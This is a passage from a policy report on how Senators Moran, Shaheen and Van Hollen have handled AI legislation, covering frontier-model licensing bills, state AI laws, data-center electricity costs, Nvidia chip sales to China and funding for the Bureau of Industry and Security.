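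The sponsors had tried to answer such objections in advance. They said their plan covered only the most advanced models, ones "still yet to be developed," and the bill stated that new rules should not keep new companies out of the market. That is a fairly good answer on small companies, since few could have afforded such a large training run. It is weaker for the leading developers, for whom a 90-day delay could be costly, and it does not settle whether a new office could judge these risks well. The voluntary approach also has a weakness, because it depends on the most reckless company agreeing to take part.

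### Moran since January 2025

Neither bill seems to have been reintroduced. Romney, the lead sponsor of S. 5616, retired from the Senate in January 2025. The closest successor is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) introduced that September without Moran. It is stricter, barring developers from releasing an advanced system until it met criteria set by an Energy Department program, according to PYMNTS. The program would also collect data on the loss-of-control scenarios that MIRI wanted covered.

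Moran's own AI bills of 2026 are about helping people use the technology. He introduced both with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee:

- The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act (S. 3888, February 12) would have the Commerce Department develop training materials on using AI for tasks such as accounting, marketing and exporting. The department could also make grants to organizations that give the training, with at least a quarter of the money going to small businesses in rural or underserved areas, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Moran Reintroduce Bill to Help Small Business Leverage AI Tools* (2026).
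- The *NSF AI Education Act of 2026* (S. 3957, March 2) would let NSF award scholarships for the study of AI, including its use in farming, teaching and manufacturing. It would also create at least five AI centers at community colleges and vocational schools, and set up competitions for ways to teach AI to a million or more workers by 2030.

Moran presented the education bill as good for Kansas. "The future of our state depends on a strong workforce," he said in *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster AI Education*. Part of the bill would pay for AI research and training through land-grant universities, which have long done agricultural work and include Kansas State.

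Moran was working on both AI risk and AI promotion in 2024 and has since revived only the promotion work, which is less controversial. The Commerce Committee had approved earlier versions of both training bills in the previous Congress, when Cantwell was its chair, according to *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Cantwell-Moran Bills to Boost AI Education*. Moran may not have simply lost interest in risk, since a licensing bill would have had poor prospects with Romney gone and a president opposed to most AI regulation, but he does not seem to have explained the choice publicly.

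Both training bills would authorize programs without funding them. Moran's fiscal 2027 draft keeps NSF's funding about level, so new AI scholarships would have to compete for money with the agency's existing programs.

### State AI laws

All three senators have voted once on whether Washington should override state AI laws. The Republican budget bill of 2025 contained a moratorium that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. A majority of Republican governors objected, as did a group of parents whose children had died after online harms, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* lists Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only no vote, so Shaheen, Moran and Van Hollen all voted with the majority.

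The vote is weak evidence of what any of them thinks, because even Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main champion, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. A senator could also have opposed this version and still wanted a single national standard.

Van Hollen has since taken a clearer position. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to limit state AI laws. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded with a bill to bar the administration from spending federal money to carry out the order, and Van Hollen was among the senators who backed it, according to Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* (2025). As CJS chair, Van Hollen could also try to write such a ban into a yearly funding bill, though Trump would have to sign it. Neither Moran nor Shaheen seems to have said much about state AI laws beyond the July vote.

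### Data centers and electricity bills

Van Hollen's main AI-related bill, the *Power for the People Act of 2026*, is about electricity prices. Utilities often spread the cost of new power plants and lines across all their customers, so households may pay for equipment that a data center needs. The bill, which he introduced in January 2026, says data centers are on course to more than double their electricity use by 2028. It would direct states and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power transmission, to keep companies from passing the cost of new data centers on to other customers.

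At a press conference on March 5, Van Hollen said consumers should not have to pay for data centers run by "the richest companies on the planet," Winebrenner reported for Capital News Service. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had already made pledges about power costs, which the White House promoted as a step toward affordable energy. Van Hollen replied that "the only way you can actually defend consumers is to pass the law," according to ArcaMax.

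Power costs were rising across Maryland, and members of both parties in the state's delegation supported the bill. Two House Democrats, Kweisi Mfume of Maryland and Paul Tonko of New York, introduced a companion in April. Congress came closer to acting on electricity than on any other AI issue in 2026. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on power costs.

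Van Hollen does not seem to have applied the same reasoning to frontier models, where safety testing also depends largely on voluntary agreements. He was not an original sponsor of S. 5616 and has no prominent bill of his own on the subject.

Shaheen has the thinnest record on regulation of the three. She was not an original sponsor of S. 5616 either, although Hassan, New Hampshire's other senator, was. Apart from the moratorium vote, she appears to have taken no prominent position on state AI laws, data-center power costs or the safety of frontier models. Her public work on AI has mostly been about keeping advanced chips out of China.

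## AI chip sales to China and the budget for export controls

Shaheen has opposed the Trump administration's chip sales to China in letters, joint statements and two bills. Van Hollen has attacked the government's plan to take a share of the proceeds, and Moran has proposed a large budget increase for BIS, which licenses the exports. The administration still decides which sales to approve. Since July 2025 it has allowed sales to China of two Nvidia AI chips that Washington had earlier blocked, the H20 and the more powerful H200.

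### How a chip export license works

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the chip's performance, destination and buyer. Advanced AI chips going to China need one. So do those going to a company elsewhere whose parent is Chinese, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other departments and then approves the sale, denies it or approves it with conditions. Depending on the rules, officials either start from a presumption of denial or judge each application on its merits. An administration can therefore open a market by changing how officials must review applications, even if the chip stays on the control list.

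The Biden administration began restricting exports of the fastest AI chips in 2022 and updated the rules in October 2023, according to background material from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The concern was military use, since chips that train a commercial chatbot can also train models that help design weapons or run cyberattacks. A 2018 export control law, quoted by Fox News, had already made it US policy to restrict items that would make a "significant contribution to the military potential" of another country.

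### The H20 in summer 2025

Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market. David Feith testified to the Senate in June 2026 that the chip's fast memory makes it useful for running AI models at large scale. The Trump administration blocked the chip in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

Shaheen responded as the top Democrat on Foreign Relations in a July 29 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, 2025). She asked what the administration had sought from China in return for relaxing the controls, and what it had obtained. She also asked what safeguards would keep H20s from helping to modernize China's military, and how the administration planned to keep the United States ahead in AI. She gave Lutnick until August 15 to reply.

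Lutnick had already answered part of this in public on July 23, when he said the United States had offered to lift the H20 controls if China loosened its restrictions on rare earth magnets, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Lawmakers Scrutinize Move to Allow H20 Chip Sales to China*. In her letter, Shaheen complains that the administration won no concessions on critical minerals, but she does not mention his account. If Lutnick was right, her charge that the United States got nothing was too strong. His account did not answer her question about the Chinese military.

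Shaheen's main technical evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that she said had used H20s to develop a cutting-edge model. She took this as a sign of China's "diminishing reliance on the most advanced AI chips." That is a good reason to control the H20 as well as faster chips, but it also complicates the case for export controls, because blocking the best chips achieves less if Chinese developers can do well with weaker ones.

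In August the administration announced a plan to collect 15 percent of Nvidia's and AMD's sales of certain chips to China. Van Hollen called it "a terrible idea" in an interview for Semafor's *Van Hollen accuses Trump of pay-to-play on chips* (2025). He said the administration was "literally willing to sell out American national security interests for the highest bidders." He had also pressed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent at a Senate hearing about chip sales.

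Van Hollen's objection, unlike Shaheen's, was that money had entered a decision that should be about security. A payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales. He wanted experts to decide which chips could help China "leap forward" in AI, especially in military uses, and he didn't say in the interview that the H20 was one of them.

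### The SAFE CHIPS Act and the H200

On December 4, 2025, Shaheen and five other senators introduced the *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act of 2025* (S. 3374), or the SAFE CHIPS Act. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, led the bill with Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat. The other sponsors were Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania, and Democrat Andy Kim of New Jersey.

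For 30 months, the bill would have required the Commerce Department to deny licenses for exporting AI chips to China and other adversary countries if the chips were more advanced than those it already allowed. The department could then have loosened the rules, but only after notifying Congress. In Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), the sponsors said they were writing the administration's own limits into law. Using those limits helped them attract Republicans, but it also meant accepting the H20 sales Shaheen had criticized in July.

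Four days later, on December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the US government. In a statement that day, Shaheen and seven other Democrats called the decision "a colossal economic and national security failure" and said the chips would help China's military build deadlier weapons and carry out more effective cyberattacks (Senator Jack Reed, *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump's U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*).

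Van Hollen was not one of the eight. He, Shaheen and Moran also did not sign a separate letter to Lutnick, led by Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, that Senator Ron Wyden describes in *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration's Decision* (2025). The letter quotes the Justice Department's description of such chips as "integral to modern military applications." A missing signature is weak evidence of a senator's position, especially given what Van Hollen had said in August. But Warren, the top Democrat on the Banking Committee, has been much more visible on chip sales than Van Hollen.

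BIS put the H200 policy into a rule in January 2026. Applicants must show that the sale won't reduce the chip production available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the product. The rule also bars sales to military users, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200*. BIS had issued the first license by mid-March, Bloomberg Law reported in *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026).

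### The case for selling

The administration defended H20 sales to China by arguing that China gained little from the chip. Lutnick called it Nvidia's "fourth-best chip" and said it was comparable to the best from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. If China can already make an equivalent, a ban mostly reduces Nvidia's sales.

That argument doesn't work for the H200, which the eight Democrats called "vastly more capable than anything China can make." Supporters of the sales rely on the same point. Nextgov reported that some House Republicans said the United States could restrain China's AI ambitions by making it dependent on a good American chip that it can't produce, while keeping Nvidia's better Blackwell chips at home. Nvidia has long argued, similarly, that Chinese developers who can't buy its products will build on Huawei's.

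The dispute over the H200 is therefore mostly about timing. Chinese companies would get more computing power immediately, while any American leverage from their dependence would come later, and only if Washington were willing to cut them off. The Democrats emphasized the immediate gain, pointing out that DeepSeek had recently named the lack of advanced American chips as its biggest obstacle in competing with US companies. This is better evidence than Shaheen's July example, though it fits poorly with her earlier suggestion that China was becoming less dependent on such chips.

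The Chinese government's behavior complicates both arguments. In January, Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy them only when absolutely necessary, according to a Reuters report cited by Nextgov. If China refuses to buy the chips, it won't become dependent on them or gain much from them. The refusal may not have lasted. By November 2026, documents showed that the administration had approved very large sales to Chinese companies, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026).

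### Rival bills and the defense bill

The SAFE CHIPS Act went to the Banking Committee and was still there in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025*. In 2025, it already competed with a milder measure in the Senate's version of that year's defense policy bill, requiring chip companies to offer their products to American buyers before selling them to countries of concern. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying this would "solve a problem that does not exist."

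The AI OVERWATCH Act, led in the Senate by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, has gone furthest. Shaheen is also an original cosponsor of this bill, along with Warren, Cotton, Ricketts and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, according to the U.S. Senate's *AI Overwatch Final Bill Text*. Since Shaheen, Cotton and Ricketts had sponsored the SAFE CHIPS Act, they probably saw the newer bill as a second route to a similar goal.

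By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three export control measures to the next defense bill, and Beijing was denouncing them, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Two of the measures appear to be the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and that congressional leaders could release the defense bill within days.

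If the package passes, Shaheen will leave the Senate having cosponsored a law on AI chips, though a weaker one than the SAFE CHIPS Act she proposed in December 2025. She wanted to set the limit on sales to China just above the H20, and Congress may now set it just above the H200. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, a year less than the SAFE CHIPS Act's freeze. The administration already keeps Blackwells out of China but allows H200s in case by case.

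### Smuggling and the latest hearings

Chips also reach China without a license. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told the Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had followed the rules. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Van Hollen, who helps write the department's budget, sits on the committee and could question Lutnick at that hearing.

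Some companies rent computing power instead of smuggling chips. Chinese developers have been using advanced American chips over the internet from data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, Scott said in his opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). BIS had restricted this practice in November with a rule that requires exporters to get a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters also need licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company that meets reporting requirements.

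The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Shaheen, Banks, Schumer, Colleagues Demand Apple Reject Chinese Military-Linked Chips* describes another of Shaheen's recent efforts on chips, a bipartisan letter asking Apple not to use memory chips from two companies linked to China's military. She and Van Hollen also joined eight other Democrats on the committee in saying that Trump had not used his 2026 Beijing summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping to advance any objectives important to Americans.

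### The budget for BIS

The best evidence of Moran's position on export controls is his draft for fiscal 2027, which would give BIS more than twice what it had in fiscal 2025. He was not an original sponsor of the SAFE CHIPS Act or the AI OVERWATCH Act.

| Proposal or law | Money for BIS |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 law | $191 million |
| Fiscal 2026, White House request | $303 million |
| Fiscal 2026, Senate committee bill | $211 million |
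| Fiscal 2026 law | $235 million |
| Fiscal 2027, House bill | $450 million |
| Fiscal 2027, Moran's draft | $414.2 million |

Moran and Van Hollen initially proposed a smaller budget increase for BIS than the president did. In July 2025 both confirmed that their bill contained an increase, though neither could remember the amount. "It's a healthy amount, believe me," Van Hollen said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025). The bill gave BIS $211 million, about 10 percent more than the year before, while the administration had requested a 59 percent increase. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) notes that the House had also offered more. The final law provided $235 million, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science,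 and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* presents as money to strengthen enforcement. In his own announcement, posted by Capitol Releases, Moran listed export control enforcement among the bill's investments.

The November 2026 draft goes much further, raising the bureau's budget by $179 million, or about 76 percent. That increase is about 16 times CAISI's whole budget, and the same bill appears to cut NIST. The House would go higher, to $450 million, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The two chambers are only $36 million apart, so a large increase is likely if Congress finishes the bill. Another stopgap would probably hold BIS near $235 million, just as its November rule adds to the number of licenses it has to review.

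The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the draft gives only a broad purpose for the increase, "to protect valuable, advanced technologies from foreign adversaries." The bill's paragraph on BIS covers the bureau's work at home and abroad and allows it to reward informers. It sets no minimum for enforcement and does not mention AI chips. BIS could keep $94 million of the total until it is spent, which would make multiyear projects easier to plan.

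### What enforcement money can do

More money would help most against smuggling, such as when a company in Malaysia buys servers full of Nvidia chips and secretly ships them to China. With more agents, BIS could visit more warehouses and data centers to check whether the servers are at the locations listed in the paperwork. It could also follow up more tips and build more cases for prosecutors. A whistleblower program like the one the Appropriations Committee backed in July 2025 could help too, since employees often know about a diverted shipment before the government does.

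The money is less useful once BIS has licensed a sale. Officials can vet the Chinese buyer and check whether it follows the license's conditions, but China's government encourages civilian companies to share technology with its military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce." If the buyer obeys every condition, BIS has no violation to investigate, even if the chips help China catch up in AI.

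A larger budget could even lead to more sales, because the same account pays for the staff who process license applications. Moran's increase therefore does not show what he thinks of the H200 policy, since both opponents of the sales and supporters who want the conditions enforced would vote for it. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican in the House, was one such supporter. In January he welcomed the H200 rule and warned that it would be only as good as the government's willingness to enforce it.

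The CJS leaders' stronger tool is a spending ban, which they could try to write into the yearly bill, as they could with Trump's order on state AI laws. This ban would bar BIS from using any of its funds to approve H200 licenses for China. Since the chips can't legally go there without a license, the sales would have to stop. But Trump, who approved the sales, would have to sign the bill.
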